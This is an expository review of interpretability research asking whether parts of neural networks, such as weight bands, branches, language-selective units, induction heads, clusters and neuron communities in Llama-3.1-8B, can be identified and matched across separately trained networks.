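Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, describe horizontal stripes in the weights of the final convolutional layer, the last to process an image position by position. They compressed each neuron's incoming weights into three numbers per position and displayed these as colors. The stripes were so uniform that the researchers at first suspected a bug. The stripes appeared in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet.

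Most modern networks, though not AlexNet, average over all positions after the last convolutional layer, which discards information about where things are. The researchers guessed that the stripes preserve information about vertical position, and tested this on a small network. When they trained it on images rotated by 90 degrees, the stripes rotated too. When they removed the averaging, the stripes vanished. Both results held when they retrained the larger networks, except that VGG19 kept its stripes without the averaging.

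Anyone can see weight banding before knowing what the layer does, which is not true of most candidate landmarks. It also indicates in advance that the layer's neurons track vertical position. But it marks an entire layer, which was already easy to find because the designer put it last.

Some networks split a layer's neurons into groups, called branches, that cannot exchange information until they rejoin later. AlexNet's designers split its first two layers to train it on two processors, and noticed that black-and-white edge detectors gathered in one branch and color detectors in the other. Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *Branch Specialization* that the same separation appears consistently when AlexNet is retrained, when other architectures have a similar split, and when the training images show places instead of objects.

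InceptionV1 has more striking examples. In one layer, all nine detectors that distinguish color from black and white are in a branch with only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If features landed on neurons at random, the probability of this would be

$$\binom{32}{9}\Big/\binom{256}{9}\approx2.5\times10^{-9}$$

In the next layer, all 30 curve-related features are in a branch with 96 of the 480 neurons, which is even less likely to happen by chance. These calculations rule out chance within one network but don't show whether the grouping recurs in others. Voss and colleagues say curve branches seem to be common elsewhere, but they had carefully characterized only this one.

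Branches could be better landmarks than single neurons, because the designer fixes them in advance. In InceptionV1, the branch with the curve detectors has larger filters than its neighbors, so a researcher could find it in a retrained network without testing any responses, then check whether it specialized in curves again. AlexNet's two branches have the same design, so presumably either can end up with the color detectors, and a researcher could tell them apart only by what they detect.

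Voss and colleagues suspect that branches only make an existing division visible. In a version of InceptionV1 with no split in its first layers, the main pattern in the connections between those layers also separated color from black and white. Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists who commented on the article, found it striking that specialization can arise without rules specific to each branch. They wrote that many of their colleagues would expect areas of the neocortex to need their own developmental mechanisms.

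### Borrowing the language localizer

Neuroscientists don't always have an independent landmark either. The position of the language areas varies between people, so researchers find them by function, as *TopoLM* (2024) explains. They scan each person reading sentences and lists of made-up words, and pick out the places that respond more to the sentences. This procedure is called a functional localizer.

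AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, did the same with 18 language models. They fed in 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the values in the residual stream after every layer. For LLaMA-3-8B this gives 32 layers × 4,096 coordinates, or 131,072 "units". They ranked the units by a $t$-value:

$$t=\frac{\bar x_S-\bar x_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240+s_N^2/240}}$$

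Here $\bar x_S$ and $\bar x_N$ are a unit's average activation sizes for sentences and non-words, and $s_S^2$ and $s_N^2$ are the variances. The top 1% of units became the model's "language network".

The researchers then set these units to zero. Mistral-7B now continued "The quick brown fox" with a string of "fool" instead of "jumps over the lazy dog". It still completed the sentence correctly when the same number of random units were removed. Across ten models, removing even the top 0.125% of units clearly reduced scores on three language benchmarks. Like the human language areas, the selected units also responded more to new sentences than to scrambled words or to grammatical sentences made of non-words. They responded less to arithmetic and computer code.

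The effects of removal and the responses to code and arithmetic are real findings, because the researchers had chosen the units only for preferring sentences to non-words. But a localizer that takes the top 1% of units will always return some, whether or not the model has a distinct language network. In people, researchers can also check position, since the language areas are mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. Models have no equivalent except depth. Some of the chosen units may also be residual-stream coordinates that training with Adam made extreme. Removing those might disrupt the model for reasons that have little to do with language, and comparing them with random units would not reveal this.

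*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes the standard account of the brain's language network as somewhat controversial, partly because it relies so much on imaging.

Localizers for other abilities have been less successful in models. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialized units for reasoning in only three of ten models, and for theory of mind (working out what other people think) in four. Two of the same researchers worked on a larger test of 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, reported in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025). The team looked for theory-of-mind units by contrasting ten stories about a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, and for mathematical units by contrasting hard sums with easy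 ones.

Removing the top 1% of units did not reduce performance significantly more than removing random units. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did the most damage. Removing the mathematical units also hurt theory-of-mind performance more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. By contrast, *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) notes that in people, economic games and stories about moral intent activate the same region as false-belief stories. That agreement between different tests is a good reason to think the region is real. Jamaa and colleagues point out that their sets of stories and sums were narrow, so better localizers might still work.

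More specific contrasts have had mixed results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues) compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences for 67 features of English grammar in seven models. Within a model, different sentences testing the same feature consistently picked out the same units, which the model relied on. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17, but removing the English neurons reliably hurt English more in only five. The results also changed with the method of measuring a neuron's importance.

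Researchers can use the same localizer on two models and compare their "language units" as groups, but the localizer doesn't match individual units in one model to units in the other.

### Induction heads

The best-known recurring type is an attention head called the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the" again, the head helps to predict "cat". It needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information about each token to the residual stream of the next token. At the second "the", the induction head can then find the token that followed the first. Researchers identify induction heads by a prefix score, which measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

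*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists the roles that earlier work had identified for heads in four training runs of one small model. The model has two layers of eight heads each and no MLP neurons. Head 1:6 is head 6 in layer 1, with both numbers counted from 0.

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
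| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

All three types appear in every run, but the head numbers and the count of heads of each type differ. Head 1:6 is an induction head in seeds 1 and 3, but chance alone would produce one or two such matches among the four runs. The layer is the same in every run because the circuit can't work in the opposite order.

Researchers can match induction heads across networks and know a good deal about them in advance. A researcher studying a new language model can expect to find at least one, and knows that some earlier head must supply it with information. But researchers identify induction heads by their prefix score, which measures what a head does, so "induction heads attend to the token that came next" is true by definition. They can still discover other things about such a head, such as which earlier heads it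 depends on or when in training it forms.

### A body plan without a body

Wang and colleagues at the research organization Timaeus used the same four runs to follow how a model's organization develops. Biologists who study embryos often measure gene activity in many cells and draw a map with similar cells close together. Wang and colleagues made such maps for a language model, using tokens in their contexts instead of cells and a quantity called susceptibility instead of gene activity.

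Susceptibility measures how a head is involved in predicting a particular token. Suppose a researcher changes one head's weights slightly, many times over, mostly in ways that do little damage. Each time she notes how much the model's average loss rises, and how far the loss on this token exceeds the average. If the two rise together, the head was probably helping to predict the token. In symbols,

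$$\chi=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(w)-L(w^*),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big)$$

where $w^*$ stands for the trained weights, $w$ for the changed ones, $L$ for the average loss and $\ell_{xy}$ for the loss on token $y$ after context $x$. If three changes raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the token's loss exceeds the average by 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the covariance is about 0.013 and $\chi$ is about −0.013. A negative value means that the head promotes the token, and a positive one that it suppresses it.

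With 16 heads, each token gets a list of 16 numbers. The team computed these lists for 260,000 tokens and used a program called UMAP to plot the tokens so that those with similar lists sit close together. The team then colored the tokens by type, such as word beginnings, word endings, numbers, spaces and tokens that complete a repeated sequence.

The finished map, nicknamed the "rainbow serpent", is long and thin with colored stripes. Position along its length mostly reflects whether the heads as a whole promote or suppress a token, which accounts for 95% of the variation. Across its width, repeated sequences are on one side and word endings on the other. After 900 training steps there were hardly any stripes, and after 9,000 the colors were still mixed. By step 17,500 the stripes were clear and the serpent had thickened. Other measures show the induction heads forming over the same period.

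The map also revealed a "fin" that the team had not been looking for. It consists of spaces that follow other spaces, with longer runs further out. The model seems to count the spaces, but the team cannot yet explain how. The team thinks its software may have made this structure more prominent by splitting text into tokens in a way that produces many separate spaces.

All four seeds produced a serpent with similar stripes and a fin, with the same types of token in the same parts. The average susceptibilities for each type also followed similar curves during training. The fin developed differently across seeds, with a cluster of spaces breaking away from the main body during training in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4. Wang and colleagues examined the first seed more closely than the others and compared the maps largely by eye. The model has only 3 million parameters, so larger models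 may look different.

The anatomical words can mislead, because each point on the map is a token of text, not a part of the network. The serpent's "head" is no nearer to the model's output than its "tail". An experimenter can't silence the fin the way she can silence ALM, which is a place in the brain. The team suspects that the computation behind the fin involves many attention heads.

In a cell atlas, mice share the columns of the table, which are genes, but not the rows, which are cells. Here the networks share the rows, because researchers can give them all the same text, but the columns are heads in an arbitrary order. UMAP depends on the distances between rows, which don't change when the columns are reordered, so four networks can produce the same map even though nobody has matched their heads.

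The shared rows could also help match heads across networks, since a researcher could compare how head 1:6 in one network and head 1:0 in another respond to the same 260,000 tokens. Earlier work by members of the team came close to this. In all four seeds, a statistical summary of the susceptibilities in each layer picked out the previous-token, current-token and induction heads without using the prefix score. But it still relied on function, because it identified the heads by their effects on predictions.

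## Can a trained network be divided into modules?

Few neurons in a language model have a clear counterpart in a second training run, but larger parts of the network might. The usual candidate is a module, a group of units that are more tightly connected to each other, or more often used together, than they are with the rest of the network. A dozen modules would be far easier to match between runs than a thousand neurons.

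Dividing a network by how its units are connected gives a different kind of landmark from dividing it by how they are used. A researcher can divide a network by its weights without running it or knowing what any part does. To group units by use, she first has to look at what they respond to or affect.

### Where to cut

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules in the weights of image classifiers. They turned each network into a graph, a set of points joined by lines. In the simplest networks, every neuron, input pixel and output became a point. Every weight between neighboring layers became a line, and its strength was the size of the weight, ignoring the sign. They then divided the points into clusters $X_1,\dots,X_k$ and scored the division by its normalized cut, or n-cut:

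$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster $X_i$. The volume, $\operatorname{vol}(X_i)$, is the total strength of the connections at each neuron, summed over all neurons in the cluster. A low n-cut means little of the connection strength runs between clusters. The network's clusterability is how low its n-cut can go.

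Take two neurons in one layer, a1 and a2, and two in the next, b1 and b2. The lines a1–b1 and a2–b2 have strength 0.9, and the lines a1–b2 and a2–b1 have strength 0.1. Each neuron's lines therefore add up to 1. The natural division puts a1 with b1 and a2 with b2. The two weak lines cross the border, and each cluster has a volume of 2:

$$\text{n-cut}=\frac{0.2}{2}+\frac{0.2}{2}=0.2$$

No other division into two clusters comes close. Splitting the neurons by layer gives 2, and cutting off a single neuron gives $1/1+1/3\approx1.33$.

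Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the chance of leaving a cluster if you pick a cluster at random and follow one of its connections, with stronger connections more likely to be picked. In the example, this chance is 0.2/2, or 10%.

A real network has too many possible divisions to try, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which usually finds a good division but not necessarily the best one. It gives each neuron $k$ numbers, chosen so that strongly connected neurons get similar values, and then groups neurons with similar numbers. The numbers come from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the line strengths. In the four-neuron network, the first number is the same for every neuron. The second is 1 for a1 and b1 and −1 for a2 and b2, which gives the natural division.

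A low n-cut can also result from the distribution of weight sizes alone. If a network has a few large weights and thousands near zero, it is likely to have a low-scoring cut no matter where the large weights are. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network and compared its n-cut with the original's. They call a network relatively clusterable if it scores lower than its shuffled versions.

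The four weights of the small network can be arranged in six different ways. In two of them, each neuron has one strong line, and the best n-cut is again 0.2. In the other four, both strong lines meet at one neuron, which leaves another neuron in the same layer with two lines of 0.1. The cheapest cut then removes that weakly connected neuron:

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2}+\frac{0.2}{3.8}\approx1.05$$

The original network has a lower n-cut than four of the six arrangements and the same n-cut as the other two. This is weak statistical evidence, but a network with hundreds of neurons per layer has vastly more possible arrangements, and few of them will have a low n-cut by chance.

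### Trained networks against their shuffles

The main experiments used fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing. After ordinary training, the training program pruned the networks by gradually removing weights until 90% were gone. The researchers chose pruning because pressure to save connections plausibly makes biological networks modular. They divided each network into 12 clusters and compared it with 50 shuffled versions.

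They also varied the training. Dropout switches off a random set of neurons at each training step, here half of them, so that the network can't depend on any one neuron. An L1 penalty discourages large weights in proportion to their size, and an L2 penalty in proportion to their square. These are some of the results, averaged over five runs each:

| Network and task | Training | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Runs that beat all 50 shuffles |
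|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits | Pruning and L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | Pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | Pruning and dropout | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | L2, no pruning | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
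| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Pruning and dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Fully connected networks without a weight penalty passed the relative test every time, and dropout increased the margin by which they passed. The small convolutional networks, which apply each neuron at every position in the image, mostly failed. After pruning, none of them passed on either task, however they were trained. VGG, a larger convolutional network, passed reliably only when the researchers combined pruning with dropout.

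They also tested six large classifiers that other people had trained on ImageNet, comparing each with 100 shuffled versions of itself. All six were more clusterable than at least 99 of their shuffled versions. For Inception-V3, however, the margin was tiny, with an n-cut of 2.91 against an average of 2.94 for the shuffled versions. Its designers had split many of its layers into branches, and shuffling leaves those branches in place, so nearly all of its clusterability comes from the design rather than training. Its clusters are better landmarks than most because another copy of Inception-V3 will have the same branches, but researchers could have found those branches by looking at the architecture.

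With an L2 penalty, the fully connected networks sometimes had an n-cut near zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues thought these scores revealed little about most of the network, so they retrained until the score was clearly above zero. The results also depend on the number of clusters chosen, and makers of cell atlases have a similar problem. Nearly all of the 40 pruned fully connected networks beat 320 shuffles when divided into 4, 7 or 10 clusters, but none did when divided into two.

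Even the networks that pass are not very modular. An n-cut of 8.88 over 12 clusters means that about 74% of the connection strength at a typical cluster leads out of it. The figure is 77% after shuffling and 70% for networks trained with dropout. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". They are less monolithic than random networks, but someone looking at their connections would not see separate parts the way an anatomist sees the thalamus.

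### What clusterability comes from

If clusters arise because different parts of a network do different jobs, tasks that split in two should produce more of them. Filan and colleagues built such a task by squeezing two handwritten digits side by side into one picture and asking for the last digit of their sum. A network could process each half separately, then combine the results. For comparison, other networks saw two examples of the same digit and only had to name it. After pruning, all five networks that learned the sums beat their shuffles, scoring 8.46 on average against 9.18. Only three of the five that named the digit did, scoring 8.92 against 9.04.

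Another of their experiments gave evidence against the same idea. They trained networks on a mixture of handwritten digits and pictures of vertical lines to be counted. If separate regions had formed for the two kinds of picture, the mixture should have produced more clusterable networks than either kind alone. Instead, its n-cuts fell between those for the two kinds alone. The researchers warn that the line pictures were artificial, so the result may not generalize.

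The results on random noise are the most puzzling. The researchers first trained networks on 60,000 pictures of noise with random labels. The networks could not learn the labels, and training did not make them any more clusterable. The researchers then cut the number of pictures to 3,000 and trained for longer. All ten networks trained without dropout memorized the labels, and after pruning, all ten were more clusterable than their shuffled versions, by about as much as networks trained on real digits. So clusterability seems to accompany successful learning rather than training alone. But random labels have no natural subtasks, so if a network that memorizes them becomes as clusterable as one that classifies digits, clusterability alone is weak evidence that a network has divided a task into meaningful parts.

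### Do clusters have jobs of their own?

To find out what such clusters do, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, used two methods that researchers usually apply to single neurons. They call a network locally specialized if particular groups of its neurons carry out subtasks that a person could understand. They divided networks into clusters, by weights in some experiments and by correlated activity in others, and split each cluster by layer. For each resulting group, they drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

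Researchers measured the importance of a group of neurons by removing it and seeing how much accuracy the network lost. To measure its coherence, they had a computer generate a picture meant to excite the whole group at once. If one picture can strongly excite every neuron in the group, the neurons probably respond to related things.

Each group then gets a percentile $p_i$, which is low if it did better than most of its random rivals. Hod and colleagues combined the percentiles of $n$ groups into one number:

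$$F=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

If the percentiles were random, $F$ would be about 0.98. A group that ranks above all 19 of its comparison groups contributes 3.69, and one that ranks below all 19 contributes 0.025. A network with one of each has an $F$ of about 1.86, well above 0.98, even though its groups are on average no better than random ones. A high $F$ therefore means that some groups stand out, but it is weak evidence about the typical group.

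For the VGG network on CIFAR-10, clusters based on weights had an $F$ of 1.50, so unusually many were very important, but removing the typical cluster did less damage than removing a random group of neurons. In VGG-16, a version trained on ImageNet, $F$ was 2.54 and removing the typical cluster did more damage than removing a random group. The clusters were also fairly consistently coherent as measured by the designed pictures, but they did not specialize in particular categories. Removing a cluster usually spread the damage over the categories at least as evenly as removing random neurons.

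Some of the coherence is nearly automatic, because neurons grouped for responding together will naturally respond to the same picture. More interestingly, clusters based only on weights scored about as well. But Hod and colleagues point out that their tests can't identify a cluster's subtask. They recommend using the method to pick out groups worth studying more closely.

### Inputs and outputs give different modules

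Dropout made networks more clusterable in most of Filan and colleagues' experiments, which is odd because one would expect it to make networks spread each job over many neurons. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) offers an explanation. Like the microprocessor study, which Konrad Kording also co-authored, it examines whether standard ways of analyzing a system agree with one another.

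The team trained 270 small networks to classify handwritten digits and kept the 249 that did so with at least 80% accuracy. Each had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Within each layer, the researchers measured how alike every pair of neurons was and then looked for the grouping with the highest modularity score:

$$Q=\sum_c\left(e_c-a_c^2\right)$$

The term $e_c$ is the share of the layer's total similarity that is between neurons in group $c$. The term $a_c$ is the share that involves neurons in group $c$, whichever neurons they are paired with, so $a_c^2$ is the share expected within the group by chance.

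Suppose a layer has four neurons in two pairs, with a similarity of 0.5 within each pair and 0.1 between neurons of different pairs. Then $Q=1.0/1.4-0.5\approx0.21$. If the neurons in each pair become near-copies, with a similarity of 0.9, then $Q=1.8/2.2-0.5\approx0.32$. $Q$ has risen by about half, but there are still two groups, and the division of labor between them need not have changed.

In the trained networks, dropout raised $Q$ more than either weight penalty did, while the number of groups hardly changed. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes neurons redundant, perhaps so that a copy can fill in when the original is switched off. They suggest that this may also be why dropout increased clusterability in Filan and colleagues' networks. They had predicted that dropout would have the opposite effect, and they report that all four predictions they made before the experiment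 were wrong to some degree.

One of those predictions was that it wouldn't matter much how they defined similarity. They used eight measures, four "upstream" and four "downstream". Upstream measures count two neurons as similar if they react alike to the input, for instance if their activations rise and fall together over many pictures. Downstream measures count them as similar if they affect the network's output or its loss in similar ways. The upstream measures mostly agreed about which neurons belong together, and so did the downstream measures. But an upstream grouping did little to predict a downstream one, even in the same layer of the same network. Training can't explain much of the agreement among downstream measures, because that much was already present in untrained networks.

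Lange and colleagues acknowledge that these are tiny networks on an easy task. Still, the result counts against the idea that a network has a single set of modules, because the choice of measure partly determines what the modules are. A marker gene, by contrast, picks out the same D1 neurons whether a neuroscientist wants to study their inputs or their outputs.

### Skills and modules in language models

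Researchers have since looked for modules in much larger language models, mostly by examining what each part is used for. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) drew on human psychology to label multiple-choice datasets with the cognitive skills each one requires. They sorted these skills into broad functions such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition. They then used pruning to estimate how much each part of a model contributes to performance on each dataset, and combined the labels and estimates into a network that links skills to parts of the model. They call these parts "modules" and groups of parts that serve similar mixtures of skills "communities".

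All three models were variants of Llama 2. In each, the communities differed in their mixtures of skills more than chance would explain. But when the researchers grouped skills by the parts they rely on, the groups didn't match the psychological categories. Memory skills, for example, did not fall into one group.

To test whether the communities matter, the researchers trained the models further on sets of skills. In each run they changed either the community associated with those skills, an equally large random selection of parts, or the whole model. Changing the associated community altered its weights the most, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy over changing random parts. Changing the whole model worked best. If a skill resided in its associated community, adjusting that community should have improved accuracy more than adjusting random parts.

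Bhandari and colleagues compare these results with three kinds of nervous system. They write that separate subnetworks in an octopus carry out tasks largely on their own, while the human brain has specialized regions with some connections between them. The brains of birds and small mammals also have specialized parts but depend more on communication between regions, and the researchers think language models are most like these. The comparison is loose because they measured networks of model parts but took their descriptions of animal brains from other work. It places language models in a broad category but doesn't show that any community corresponds to a region of a bird's brain.

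Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for modules without choosing their functions beforehand. They ran a varied collection of texts through three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 and recorded the average size of each neuron's activation on each text, adjusted to make neurons comparable. They then aimed to sort the neurons and the texts into $K$ groups each, so that each group of neurons is especially active on its own group of texts.

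Their score for a sorting is the average activation in the matching blocks multiplied by a measure of balance:

$$B=\frac{K}{\sum_{k}\frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

where $|U_k|$ and $|S_k|$ are the numbers of neurons and texts in module $k$. With four neurons and four texts, two equal modules have two neurons and two texts each, and $B=4$. If one module has a single neuron and a single text and the other has three of each, $B$ falls to 1.8. Without this factor, the best sorting could be one giant module and a few tiny ones.

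The program moves each neuron in turn to whichever module raises the score most, then does the same with each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. With ten modules in the 3-billion-parameter model, it reached a score of 20.8, while the best of five standard clustering methods reached 12.9. This gap is expected, because the standard methods were not designed to maximize this score. Yu and colleagues also report that the modules capture meaningful topics, form a hierarchy and have a clear spatial arrangement within the model.

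They motivate the search with the human brain, whose specialized and decoupled modules, they write, allow parallel processing and reduce interference between functions. But their method would return decoupled modules for any model, because it assigns every neuron to exactly one module, a rule they adopted to simplify the problem. A neuron in the "mathematics" module may still contribute to other functions, and they suggest using activations afterwards to find which other modules it belongs to.

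One study likens language models to brains with weak localization, and the other to brains with cleanly separated modules. The two don't really contradict each other, because Yu and colleagues looked at which neurons are active together, while Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether changing one group of parts affects a skill.

### Ten million prompts

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), some of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, took the causal test much further in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They looked for small sets of MLP neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses repeatedly, working with the model's own neurons rather than features from dictionary learning. They used ten million passages from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts as prompts, each cut off where the model has to predict the next token.

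They began by estimating how much each neuron contributes to each prediction. If $h$ is the neuron's activation and $\hat y$ is the token that the model considers most likely, the score is

$$a=\left|\,h\cdot\frac{\partial\log p(\hat y)}{\partial h}\right|$$

The derivative measures how fast the log-probability of the token changes as the activation changes. Multiplying it by the activation roughly estimates how much the log-probability would change if the activation were set to zero. With an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3, the change would be about 0.6. The researchers checked this score against 28 neurons in layer 18 that earlier work had linked to addition. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 61% to 93% of them, depending on the type of problem.

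For every prompt, the researchers listed the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They then built a graph joining pairs of neurons that made the list together more often than chance would predict, because neurons that make the list often will often coincide even if they are unrelated. Two neurons that each make the list for 1% of the ten million prompts would coincide by chance on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. To be joined, they had to exceed that number by at least eight standard deviations, which means coinciding on at least about 1,250 prompts.

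The team then divided the neurons into communities with the Leiden algorithm, a standard program for finding tightly connected groups in a graph. A setting controls how finely the algorithm divides them. No single value suited every behavior, so the team used six values and pooled the results. It also set aside 17 neurons that were among the most important for more than a fifth of all prompts, which it called "always on".

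So far a community is only a set of neurons that tend to matter together. To test whether it does the work, the team used another ten million prompts and measured how far various interventions shifted the model's predictions. The measure is the KL divergence between the original probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

If the model was certain of a token beforehand, this is simply $-\ln q$ for that token. A value of 0.2 then means that its probability has fallen to 82%, and a value of 0.7 means that it has fallen to about 50%. A community had to pass three tests on the same prompt and in the same layers:

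| Test | What the researchers switch off | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community's neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All other MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones | At least 0.7 |

The last test is there because some layers contribute little to some predictions. If a layer isn't needed, any set of neurons in it would pass the sufficiency test.

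### Six neurons for "an"

One community has six neurons, each in a different layer. After the article "an", it promotes words that begin with a vowel. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally continues with "essential". Without the six neurons, its top prediction is "crucial", which makes sense but is ungrammatical after "an".

Shilov and colleagues tested the community on 8,000 randomly chosen prompts that end in "an". When they removed the six neurons, the median KL divergence was 4.99. If the model had been certain of a token, that would mean its probability fell below 1%. Removing six random neurons changed almost nothing on most prompts. They then kept the six neurons and four always-on neurons but removed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those six layers, and the median divergence was only 0.053. The six neurons are also quite specific. Among the prompts on which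 the whole community passed all the tests, 99.7% ended in the article "an".

The neurons seem to work by a kind of redundant voting. The researchers tried all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts. The neuron in layer 14 brings the divergence down from 4.56 to 0.68 on its own, but removing any one of the six while keeping the other five makes hardly any difference. Someone who switched off only one neuron at a time would conclude that none of them matters for "an". By contrast, in a community that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

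The method found thousands of communities. Some determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there"; others close parentheses, add or multiply numbers, or finish set phrases such as "each other". A language model classified 5,281 communities and assigned 42% to common phrases. Grammar accounted for just 3% of these communities but 15% of the prompts they explain, because a few grammatical rules apply very often. The researchers treat these labels as illustrative, since the model may have made mistakes.

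Some community passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, in at least four layers on 8.7%, and in at least twelve on 3.3%. The community explains only what the MLP neurons in those layers contribute to the prediction, while the attention heads and all the other layers operate as usual. In a smaller comparison, communities whose neurons had been shuffled between them covered about 3% of prompts, against 10% for the real ones, so a good part of the 10.3% is beyond chance, but not all of it.

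Roughly nine prompts in ten remain unexplained, and some of them may depend on small groups of neurons that the method missed. The method examines only the last token of each prompt, so it can't find a group that reads a number at one position and uses it at another. It also assigns each neuron to only one community at each setting. The results also depended on the choice of texts. The researchers suspect that training concentrates frequent computations that need an exact answer, such as closing a parenthesis, in a few neurons, but they haven't tested this.

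In a side experiment, they ranked neurons by activation alone, ignoring the effect on the prediction. The resulting communities covered between 2.5% and 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled ones. So in this model, the most active neurons are often not the ones that matter for predicting the next word. This fits the gap that Lange and colleagues found between upstream and downstream measures, and it is a reason to be careful with modules identified only by joint activity. It doesn't refute Yu and colleagues, who used a different model and looked for much larger modules tied to topics.

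### Has anyone found the same module twice?

These studies offer very little evidence that researchers can find the same module in another network. Filan and colleagues trained five or ten networks in each condition but compared only their scores, not their clusters, so nothing links cluster 3 in one run to cluster 3 in the next. Hod and colleagues likewise pooled statistics from five networks. Lange and colleagues compared groupings only within one layer of one network. Shilov and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B, and the neuron in its layer 14 that helps with "an" has no known counterpart in other models.

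Bhandari and colleagues found similar overall patterns in three variants of one model family. Versions made by further training the same weights keep most of their organization, so this similarity is more like that between one animal before and after learning than that between two animals. Yu and colleagues applied their method to three sizes of Qwen2.5, but they scored each model separately.

The closest match between models is in the kinds of neuron found at a certain depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons which lower the scores of particular tokens become common near the end of GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the communities that suppress or promote particular tokens are also concentrated in the last of the layers examined. This gives researchers some reason to look for such neurons in the late layers of other language models, but it doesn't identify any particular neuron.

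A direct test would not be hard to design. In the fully connected networks, the clusters include input pixels, which stay the same from run to run, so a researcher could check whether the same pixels end up together each time. In the two-digit task, for instance, every run might have a cluster attached mainly to the left half of the picture. The researcher could match clusters this way without measuring activations, then test whether the matched clusters do the same thing.

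For language models, she could run the same prompts through a second model, find its communities and pair those that explain the same prompts. She would be matching them by function, but she could still learn whether the second model's "an" community is at a similar depth, whether it also has about six neurons, and whether those neurons also contribute redundantly or the community depends on a single one.

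## Can a network be trained to have an anatomy?

If researchers can't find matching parts in two finished networks, a designer could try to build them in. Brains get their landmarks partly from genetic cell types and the need to limit wiring. Whittington and Dorrell argue that these put different constraints on different neurons. A designer can imitate cell types by labeling neurons before training, and wiring limits by giving neurons positions in space. Another option is to remove so many connections that the rest are easy to follow. A label or position is a useful landmark only if it predicts something about what a neuron does, and if the prediction still holds when someone retrains the network from another seed.

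### Ten tags

Filan and colleagues, who measured how well image classifiers divide into clusters, also tried to make them divide better. Their cheapest method acts only once, before training. They give each hidden neuron one of $c$ tags at random. They then multiply every weight between neurons with different tags by a number $\beta$ below 1, and every weight between neurons with the same tag by

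$$1+(1-\beta)(c-1)$$

They used ten tags and $\beta=0.6$, so weights within a tag grow by a factor of 4.6 and weights between tags shrink to 0.6 of their size. About one pair of neurons in ten shares a tag, so the average size of a weight stays the same: $0.1\times4.6+0.9\times0.6=1$. This holds for any $c$ and $\beta$:

$$\frac1c\big[1+(1-\beta)(c-1)\big]+\frac{c-1}{c}\,\beta=1$$

Keeping the average matters because networks can train badly if their starting weights are much too large or too small. With these settings, 46% of the connection strength between hidden layers starts out within tags, compared with 10% in an ordinary network.

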